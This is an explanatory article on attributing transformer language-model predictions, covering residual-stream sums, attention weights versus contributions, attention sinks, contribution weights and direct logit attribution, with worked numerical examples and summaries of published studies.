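# Attributing a transformer's predictions: what attention weights leave out and how to account for the rest

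## What does a transformer add up when it predicts the next token?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers use attribution to explain individual predictions. It divides a prediction into shares and credits each share to something that helped produce it, such as a word of the prompt or a part of the network. The model's attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly one position in the text draws on each earlier position, give only part of the explanation because they are one factor in a longer calculation. Most of the rest of that calculation is addition, which makes a fuller accounting possible.

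The example here comes from *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Given "A report about the Impressionists", why does a model continue with "has" instead of "have"? The verb should agree with the singular "report", but the plural "Impressionists" comes right before it and could lead the model to predict "have".

### From tokens to logits

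The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the five words is one token. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector, the *embedding*, and some models, such as GPT-2, add a second vector for the token's position. The result is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each position to which every later part of the network adds its output. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself.

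In each layer, several *attention heads* run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then reads the updated stream and adds its own output. The models considered here are *decoder-only*, which means that a head at one position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions, so "report" can affect the prediction at "Impressionists" only through one or more heads.

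Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters a layer, and $\hat{x}_j$ for the normalised copy that the head reads. The head multiplies $\hat{x}_i$ at the current position by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a *query*, and multiplies $\hat{x}_j$ at each available position by $W_K$ to get a *key*. The dot product of the two, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, is the *attention score* $s_{ij}$. A softmax then turns the scores into *attention weights*, which are positive and sum to 1:

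$$s_{ij}=\frac{(\hat{x}_iW_Q)\cdot(\hat{x}_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The full table of weights, with one row for each position, is the head's *attention pattern*.

The weights fix the proportions of a mixture. What goes into the mixture comes from two further matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Multiplying $\hat{x}_j$ by both gives the *value output* $v_j$, the vector that position $j$ supplies through this head. The head adds up the value outputs, each scaled by its weight:

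$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad v_j=\hat{x}_jW_VW_O.$$

Elhage and colleagues call the two halves of this calculation the *QK circuit*, which determines where the head attends, and the *OV circuit*, which determines what it writes once it attends there. Each head's output is a separate term, though this is usually hard to see in code, which joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer.

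The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies its normalised input by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, passes each resulting number through a curved activation function $g$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$m_i=g(\hat{x}_iW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

Each number in the output of $g$ is the activation of one *neuron*, and the MLP's output is the sum of the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$, each scaled by its neuron's activation. Many current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two such intermediate vectors. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes a transformer layer with this kind of MLP, and the layer still simply adds both of its updates to the stream.

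Normalisation keeps the inputs to these calculations at a steady size. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The newer RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both then apply learned adjustments to each dimension. In the now usual *pre-normalisation* design, the operation changes the copy that a component reads but not the stream, so the stream can remain a running total.

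After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the stream at the final position $n$ again and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product with each column is that token's *logit*, or raw score. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### The sum behind one logit

Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector is the embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs wrote at that position:

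$$x_n^L=x_n^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_h h_n^{l,h}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m_n^l.$$

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its sum has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. (Models with bias vectors have some constant terms as well.) Now let $\tilde{u}_w$ be the unembedding column for token $w$, with the final normalisation's scaling on this run already multiplied in. A dot product distributes over a sum, so

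$$\text{logit}_w=x_n^0\cdot\tilde{u}_w+\sum_{l,h}h_n^{l,h}\cdot\tilde{u}_w+\sum_l m_n^l\cdot\tilde{u}_w,$$

again up to constants. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, take the division one step further and split each attention term by source position, which the head equation allows.

The sum can be worked out by hand for an invented model with one head, one MLP and a two-dimensional residual stream. The model has no normalisation, and its unembedding columns are (1, 0) for "has" and (0, 1) for "have". At the last position, the embedding of "Impressionists" is (0.2, 1.0), which favours the plural verb. The head gives "report" a weight of 0.5 and "Impressionists" a weight of 0.3, and their value outputs are (2, −1) and (0.5, 1.5). The other three words share the remaining 0.2, and their value outputs are zero. The MLP adds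 (0.4, −0.2) to the stream.

| Term | Added to "has" | Added to "have" | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Impressionists" | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| Head, from "report" | 1.00 | −0.50 | +1.50 |
| Head, from "Impressionists" | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| MLP | 0.40 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Total | 1.75 | 0.75 | +1.00 |

The logit for "has" is one higher than the logit for "have". The head contributes +1.2 to that difference, combining a large push toward "has" from "report" with a small push toward "have". In the real GPT-2 Small, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues traced the difference between "has" and "have" back to the input and also found that the model relied on "report".

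### Making attention linear by freezing it

The sum shows what each component wrote. Tracing what made a component write it is harder, because an attention head uses its input to compute the query, the key and the value, and applies a softmax to the query-key scores. If two earlier components each wrote part of $x_j$, the head's output generally does not equal the sum of its outputs for the two parts separately.

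*Freezing* removes this obstacle. Elhage and colleagues describe running the model twice, first to record every attention pattern and then with the recorded patterns as fixed numbers. They study models without MLPs and set normalisation aside, so the second run's logits are a linear function of the input tokens. In a model with normalisation, we also freeze each scale, which is the standard deviation or root mean square that the model divided by on the first run. The head equation then contains only constants and $x_j$, so the head's output splits into a separate part for each writer's part of $x_j$. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes both attention patterns and scales to trace computations through an 18-layer model.

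A frozen model reproduces the recorded run exactly, but it can differ from the real model once the input changes. It shows what moved between positions but not why a head attended where it did. Holding the normalisation scale fixed also introduces an error when estimating the effect of removing a term, because removing it would have changed the scale.

The MLP remains nonlinear even when attention and normalisation are frozen. For example, a neuron's activation function might pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If one earlier component sends this neuron +3 and another sends −2, it outputs 1. Separately, the two inputs would have produced 3 and 0, which add up to 3, not 1. The neuron's effect on the residual stream is linear in its activation, so crediting neurons is straightforward, but dividing a neuron's activation among its inputs requires another rule.

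Some of the largest recent open-weight models also depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer:

$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l).$$

Here $X_l$ holds all the streams, $F_l$ is the layer's own computation, and the mixing matrices $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ depend partly on the input. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi (2026) announced in July, uses *attention residuals*. In the formula given in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer's input is a softmax-weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. The standard design in effect gives each term in this sum a weight of one.

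Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to several. But if the mixing weights are also frozen, the final vector is again a linear combination of component outputs, each multiplied by a coefficient from the layers it passed through. Attention is a bigger difficulty in the Kimi models. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that 69 of the 93 layers in both K3 and its successor K3.1 Pro use Kimi Delta Attention. This mechanism updates a running memory instead of taking a softmax over earlier positions, so the head equation above does not describe those layers as written.

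### Three choices in every attribution

Two attributions of the same prediction can disagree without either being wrong, because they may differ in the quantity they explain, the units they credit, or the rule they use to divide the quantity among those units.

The quantity being attributed may be a logit, a difference between two logits, or a probability. A single logit is easy to divide among components but hard to interpret. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so a component that does this accounts for a large share of the logit for "has" without influencing the prediction. One solution is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. Another is *contrastive attribution*, which explains the logit of the predicted token minus that of a chosen alternative, the *contrastive target*, so that anything that raises both equally cancels out. The choice of target affects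 what the attribution explains. Comparing "has" with "have" isolates the verb's number, while comparing "has" with "was" would bring out its tense.

Users of a model usually care about probabilities, but the final softmax stops the shares from adding up. In the invented model, with only two candidates, "has" has a probability of 0.731. Removing the head's output from the final sum lowers it by 0.281, removing the MLP's lowers it by 0.132, and removing the embedding raises it by 0.127. These changes add up to a drop of 0.286, but the amount to be explained is 0.231, because an empty sum would give each word a probability of 0.5. The same three terms do add up exactly to the logit difference.

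A different rule can divide the probability exactly. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at several depths and credits each chosen layer with the change in probability since the previous one. In a small Llama model's answer about the capital of Vietnam, layer 16 received 0.59 of a total of 1.00 for the second half of "Hanoi". However, the method counts only what can be read out at each depth, so it leaves out what a layer's output does inside later layers. The shares also change depending on which layers are chosen.

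Units may be input tokens, components such as heads and MLPs, or *paths*, which are complete routes such as the one from "report" through a particular head and then a particular MLP to the logit. The table above mixes two kinds, since it splits the head by source position but leaves the MLP whole. A source position and an input token are the same thing in a one-layer model, but they differ deeper in a network because the stream at "report" has by then taken in information from the words before it.

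The dot product determines how to divide credit at the last step, and freezing the attention weights extends that rule back through attention. At the MLP neuron with inputs +3 and −2, reasonable rules give different answers. One rule divides the output of 1 in proportion to the inputs, giving shares of +3 and −2. Another removes each input in turn and records the change in output. Removing the +3 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so that input scores +1, and removing the −2 raises the output from 1 to 3, so that input scores −2.

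The first rule satisfies *conservation*, meaning that its shares add up to the quantity being explained. The second does not, because its scores sum to −1. Conservation alone doesn't show that the division is right, since infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 1. A share's *sign* shows whether it pushed the quantity up or down. A method that reports only magnitudes would list "report" and "Impressionists" as influences on the verb without showing that they pushed in opposite directions.

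A *contribution* is a share of the sum that the model computed on this run. It differs from a *causal effect*, which is how much the output changes when we remove or replace something and run the model again, so that everything downstream can respond. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and removing it makes a later head add 1.5 more than before. The first head's contribution is 2 and its causal effect is 0.5.

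In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both the contributions and the causal effects of layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters. To measure contributions, they projected each layer's output onto the logit of the model's top choice, with the final normalisation scale frozen. To measure causal effects, they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt and let the rest of the model recompute. The two measures disagreed substantially in most layers. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) divide credit without any intervention, and they acknowledge the same limit, that a component can contribute a great deal and still be causally unnecessary.

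## Why is an attention weight not a measure of contribution?

Researchers have often drawn attention weights as a heatmap over a text and read it as showing which words a model relied on. Two 2019 papers disagreed about whether this reading is justified. Both studied recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, an older kind of network than the transformer, but their results are still useful because they show that attention weights can be informative without measuring how much each word contributed.

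### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify film reviews, news articles and hospital records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their main experiments, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text word by word in both directions, produced one vector for each word. The attention layer gave each vector a weight, and the output layer made its prediction from the weighted sum.

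Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient and the change in the output when the word is deleted. The gradient, which they computed with the attention weights frozen, shows how quickly the output changes as the word's input changes slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention's τ averaged 0.37 with the gradient and was about 0.30 with deletion. On posts about hockey or baseball, its τ with the gradient was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. They caution that neither comparison measure is a ground truth and that a large number of irrelevant words can lower τ. Still, the gradient and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

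When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processed each word by itself, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect the LSTM lowers τ because the vector at one word may hold information from any other word in the text. The same problem arises in the deeper layers of a transformer.

Next, they changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the alternative weights highlight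 "was", yet the classifier's output is 0.01 either way. For records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights changed the output a lot, probably because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier reduces the whole weighted sum to one number, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same number.

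They first forced all the weights to be equal. On news articles this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the hockey and baseball posts it fell from 0.942 to 0.934, and on the diabetes records it fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news and sports datasets, reasoning that attention cannot be the explanation where the model does not need it. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives look less remarkable.

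In another test, they imposed the LSTM model's attention weights on a simpler classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The table gives that classifier's F1 scores with four kinds of weights. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Weights used by the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
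| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversarial model, a complete network, to reproduce the original model's predictions with very different attention weights. Some such models predicted about as accurately as the original on all four datasets, which supports Jain and Wallace's claim that the weights are not unique. However, moving the weights this far made the predictions match the original's less closely than the search on single texts had suggested. The simple classifier also performed poorly with the adversarial weights on three of the four datasets. It performed well with the LSTM model's own weights, so those weights must contain information about which words matter.

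Neither paper shows that a word's attention weight equals its influence, and neither tested a transformer language model, in which hundreds of attention heads run in parallel and in succession.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to use the information in attention weights for modern language models. They define the influence of a *source*, such as a sentence or token in the prompt, as a causal effect: how much removing it lowers the probability of the model's response. Measuring this directly takes many runs of the model for each response. Their method, AT2, instead learns to predict the effect from the attention weights. It gives source $s$ the score

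$$\tau_s=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{l,h}\,A_{l,h}(s),$$

where $A_{l,h}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$ is a learned number, one for each head.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran 32 trials on each. In each trial, they blocked attention to each source with probability one half and recorded the new probability of the response. They adjusted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these results. Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but it happens only once. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

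On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model, AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every response. This held even for Phi-3.5-Mini, where averaging the attention weights over all heads worked poorly. In one example that suggests why, the model was asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head attended to the three distances that the answer mentioned, but others attended to seemingly unrelated words, which an average would count equally. Using AT2's scores to remove low-scoring passages from the prompt also improved answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark with many irrelevant passages.

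AT2 shows that attention weights can predict influence once a learned rule combines them. But it has only one coefficient per head, so a weight of 0.3 on a comma counts as much as a weight of 0.3 on a name if the same head assigned both. To distinguish the two tokens' contributions, we need to look at the vectors the head moves.

### Weight times value output

A head's output is the sum of the terms $a_{ij}v_j$, one for each source position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring each term by its length, or *norm*. Since the weight is a positive number, the norm of a term is just the weight times the norm of the value output:

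$$\lVert a_{ij}v_j\rVert=a_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert.$$

Halving the value output therefore shrinks a token's term exactly as much as halving its attention weight. Here is an invented head that attends to three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Value output | Weight × value output | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | (2, 1) | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | (−1, 4) | (−0.10, 0.40) | 0.41 |

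Token A receives the most attention but contributes the least to the head's output. The head outputs (0.37, 0.60), and dropping A's term would change that only to (0.30, 0.60). If we replace every weight in an attention pattern with the corresponding weighted norm, we get a *value-weighted attention pattern*. It has the same layout as the original and makes an equally simple heatmap, but its rows no longer sum to 1.

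The sum also helps explain why shuffling attention weights can have so little effect. If B and C had identical value outputs, swapping their weights would change the heatmap but not the sum, so the prediction would stay the same.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. They used 992 sequences, each made of two consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs. Within a head, the norms of the value outputs had a standard deviation of 0.22 times their mean, on average. For the tokens that receive the most attention, small norms largely cancel out the large weights. The rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69 for the separator token that follows each paragraph in BERT's input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

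The more strongly a head attends to the separator, the smaller the separator's vector tends to be. Earlier researchers had noticed that separators receive a lot of attention, but that changing this attention barely affects BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator as a *no-op*, when it has nothing useful to add. The small vectors support that interpretation.

Norms also differ between common and rare words. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent, the rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the norm but only 0.06 with the attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly by giving them smaller value outputs. The contrast is somewhat smaller without special tokens and punctuation, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.28.

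To test both measures against something outside the model, they trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match words between the two languages. They paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest weighted norm, then compared the pairs with a human reference. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 for weights and 25.0 for norms, compared with 28.4 and 21.0 for two dedicated alignment programs. The weights did worse mainly because tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker receive large weights despite their small vectors. Norms therefore match human word pairings better than weights do, but the model may not have relied on those words for its translation.

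Heads are also only part of what happens in a layer, because the residual stream carries each token's own vector forward. In a follow-up, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the sum to include it. BERT normalises the stream after adding the heads' outputs, so they also had to divide the normalised vector among its parts. If the vector before normalisation is $y=\sum_j y_j$, the share of part $j$ is

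$$g_y(y_j)=\frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma.$$

Here $m(y_j)$ is the part's own mean, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the whole vector, and $\gamma$ is the learned scale for each dimension. Apart from a constant term, the shares add up exactly to the output.

They then measured how much of each output comes from other tokens rather than the token's own position. They summed the contributions from other tokens, took the norm, and divided it by the sum of that norm and the norm of the token's own contribution. For BERT-base, this ratio would be 97.1% using attention weights alone. It is 85.2% using norms, 22.3% when the residual stream is also included, and 18.8% when normalisation is included too. *Attention rollout*, a method for tracing attention through many layers, assumes that the heads and the residual stream count equally, which would make the ratio 48.6%.

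These percentages may not carry over to decoder-only models. Kobayashi and colleagues link BERT's low figure to its training, in which most of the words it has to produce are already in its input. A decoder has to predict a word it has not yet received as input. But the comparison still shows that judging a layer by its attention weights alone can be misleading.

### Attention sinks

In decoder-only models, the first token often plays the same role as BERT's separator. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that this token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. Researchers call a token that attracts attention from many positions regardless of its meaning an *attention sink*. The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text, and every later position can attend to it.

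Sinks appear to be stronger in larger models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. It was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can attend to a token whose value output is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest. A heavy weight in this head can therefore produce either a large update or almost none.

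Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn attention sinks during training because sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens together too much. When they changed a single word in a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma's internal vectors if they had removed the beginning-of-text marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Models trained on short contexts formed almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the contexts grew.

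A sink that keeps a head's output small must itself have a small value output, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove. Suppose a head gives the sink $s$ a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, its output has a norm of at most $\delta$, and no value output has a norm above $V$. The sink's term equals the head's output minus the terms of all the other tokens, so

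$$(1-\epsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert\le\delta+\epsilon V.$$

If the sink has a weight of 0.9, the output norm is at most 0.05 and $V=1$, then the sink's value output has a norm of at most 0.17. The other tokens have a combined weight of only 0.1, which is too little to cancel a larger vector.

Measurements from language models fit this account. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has an unusually large residual stream vector but unusually small keys and values, so the size of a position's residual stream vector is not a measure of how much that position contributes to a head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, the first token's value vector typically had 0.05 to 0.30 times the norm of an ordinary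 value vector in the same head, measured before the output matrix.

A sink can have a small value vector and still contribute more than any other single token. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value output of norm 0.1, while 200 other tokens share the remaining weight equally and have value outputs of norm 1. The sink's weighted norm is 0.08 and each of the others has 0.001, although the others may contribute more in total. Mudarisov and colleagues found that this is common. Even after they weighted attention by norm, the first token was the most frequent top contributor in about 60% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B and 51% of those in Gemma 7B.

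Some sinks do contribute to the model's output. Fesser and colleagues also studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words, and found two kinds of sink with similar attention patterns. Many sinks in the early and middle layers were no-ops, with value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual size. Others, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary size and wrote nearly the same update to every position, which they call *broadcasting*. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero had little effect on the model's final image representations, while removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed them noticeably.

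*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in language models, too, a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. In models that process both images and text, sinks inside the image usually take between 29% and 77% of the attention that goes to the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the output's norm, according to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026). Removing them leaves the output's direction almost unchanged. In some layers of Gemma 4, however, a head can see only a limited window of recent tokens and cannot reach the sink in the text. The image sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them greatly changes the output's direction.

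Even a small value vector may matter if a head adds it at every position. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of media, describes what the sink adds as a shared bias, because most positions attend to the sink and so receive nearly the same vector from it. The effect of that vector depends on its direction, which its norm does not measure.

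### Direction and cancellation

Norms have no sign, so they hide cancellation. Suppose two tokens contribute (4, 0) and (−3, 0) after weighting. Their norms are 4 and 3, so both look important, but the head's output is only (1, 0).

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each term extends in the direction of the head's output:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{h_i\cdot(a_{ij}v_j)}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}=a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\,\cos(h_i,v_j).$$

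The cosine is 1 when the value output points the same way as the head's output, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Unlike norms, these contribution weights always sum to 1, so they satisfy conservation. The two tokens above have weights of +4 and −3, and A, B and C in the earlier example have weights of 0.05, 0.54 and 0.41.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures by using each to rank tokens in four decoder-only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the value outputs of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. If a measure is good, removing its top tokens should hurt predictions a lot and removing its bottom ones should hurt them little. Attention weights did worst, multiplying them by norms helped, and contribution weights did best across the models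 and removal rates.

Two choices limit what this comparison can establish. The main test left sinks in place because removing them would have disproportionately hurt the measures based on attention weights and norms. It also ranked tokens by the absolute value of the contribution weight, so it does not check whether a negative sign correctly identifies a token that opposes the output.

The direction of a sink's value vector also complicates the view of sinks as no-ops. Mudarisov and colleagues find that the first token's value vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens, with typical cosines between −0.1 and −0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone likewise find that sinks oppose the other tokens, and they argue that this suppresses information the head has gathered from many weakly attended tokens. A heavily attended sink may therefore reduce a head's output both by leaving less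 weight for other tokens and by subtracting some of their contribution.

Vectors can also cancel between heads. If one head takes (2, 1) from a token and another takes (−2, −1) from the same token, the vectors' norms sum to 4.47, but together the vectors add nothing to the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by adding the vectors from all heads before taking the norm. Cunningham and Muça Cirone can also compare each term with the combined output of all the heads in a layer. This puts the heads on a common scale, which attention weights cannot do because they sum to 1 in every head, however little that head adds to the residual stream.

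But a token's vector can agree with a layer's output without supporting the model's prediction. It can point the same way as everything else in the layer and still raise the logit of the wrong word, or it can be at right angles to the directions for both candidate words and directly affect neither logit. Measuring its direct effect on the prediction requires projecting the value outputs onto a logit.

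## How much does each component add directly to the logit?

*Direct logit attribution* measures what a component adds directly to a token's logit by taking the dot product of the component's output with the direction that raises that logit. It needs only one run of the model, and we can divide the logit coarsely or finely by changing how we group the terms of the final sum.

### From layers to source positions

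The final sum gives each MLP and each head its own share of the logit, and adding up the heads in a layer gives one share for that layer's attention as a whole. In the finer split by source position that Ferrando and colleagues use, the share of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

$$h_n^{l,h}\cdot\tilde{u}_w=\sum_{j\le n}a_{nj}^{l,h}\,\big(v_j^{l,h}\cdot\tilde{u}_w\big).$$

The term for position $j$ is the attention weight multiplied by the projection of the value output onto the logit. The weight is always positive, so it only scales the term, and the token's value output determines whether attending to the token raises or lowers the logit. For the five-token prompt about the Impressionists, the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small produce 720 of these terms.

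GPT-2's heads also have bias vectors, which Ferrando and colleagues divide among positions in proportion to attention weight. An attention sink can therefore receive a large share that has nothing to do with its content. Since the weights sum to 1, each head's total bias contribution is the same for every prompt, so we can list it as a separate constant instead.

In the earlier example of an invented head that attends to tokens A, B and C, suppose the unembedding columns are (0.8, 0.25) for the predicted token and (−0.2, 0.5) for the alternative. Subtracting the alternative's column from the predicted token's gives (1, −0.25), the direction that raises the logit difference. The table shows the dot product of each token's weighted value output with both columns and with their difference.

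| Token | Attention weight | Norm | Added to predicted token | Added to alternative | Added to difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.07 | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.37 | +0.02 | +0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.41 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.45 | +0.23 | +0.22 |

C's term is almost as long as B's and points largely the same way as the head's output, which is why its contribution weight was 0.41. But it works against the prediction, because it raises the predicted token's logit slightly and the alternative's much more. An attribution of the predicted token's logit alone would have shown C as weakly supporting the prediction.

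### Choosing the target

Logit differences leave out whatever raises both logits equally, and they also translate directly into probabilities. The softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by subtracting the same number from all of them. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, this number cancels when we compare two tokens $w$ and $f$:

$$\log p_w-\log p_f=\text{logit}_w-\text{logit}_f.$$

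A component that adds 0.7 to the difference therefore doubles the odds of $w$ against $f$, whatever the other components add.

When no single alternative stands out, we can subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary instead. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$\text{logit}_w-\frac{1}{V}\sum_k\text{logit}_k=\frac{1}{V}\sum_k(\text{logit}_w-\text{logit}_k),$$

so this *centred logit* is the average of the logit differences between $w$ and every token. To attribute it, we subtract the mean unembedding column from the column for $w$ before taking dot products.

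Centred logits and logit differences can rank components differently. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of every first name and nothing to any other token. Names make up a small part of the vocabulary, so the head contributes almost 3 to the centred logit of "Mary" but nothing to the difference between "Mary" and "John". The centred logit includes the head's effect in making the model predict a name, while the difference measures only the choice between the two names.

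### Heads that raise and lower the right name

In a much-studied task called *indirect object identification*, a model has to choose between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built sentences like this from 15 templates and tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 of them. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 over the other name. But the right name's probability averaged only 49%, so the model gave much of the remaining probability to words other than the two names. The logit difference doesn't measure that.

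To find the heads that act directly on the logits, Wang and colleagues used *path patching*. They ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names and recorded one head's output. They then substituted that output into the original run, but only along paths from the head to the logits that don't pass through another head. Path patching resembles direct logit attribution, but it compares the head's output with its output on another sentence and includes the head's effect through later MLPs.

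Only a few heads, all in the last three layers, had a large effect. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference considerably, while replacing head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

Wang and colleagues call heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 *name movers*. They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in the direction of its logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream vectors of names through each head's OV circuit and then through the unembedding. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

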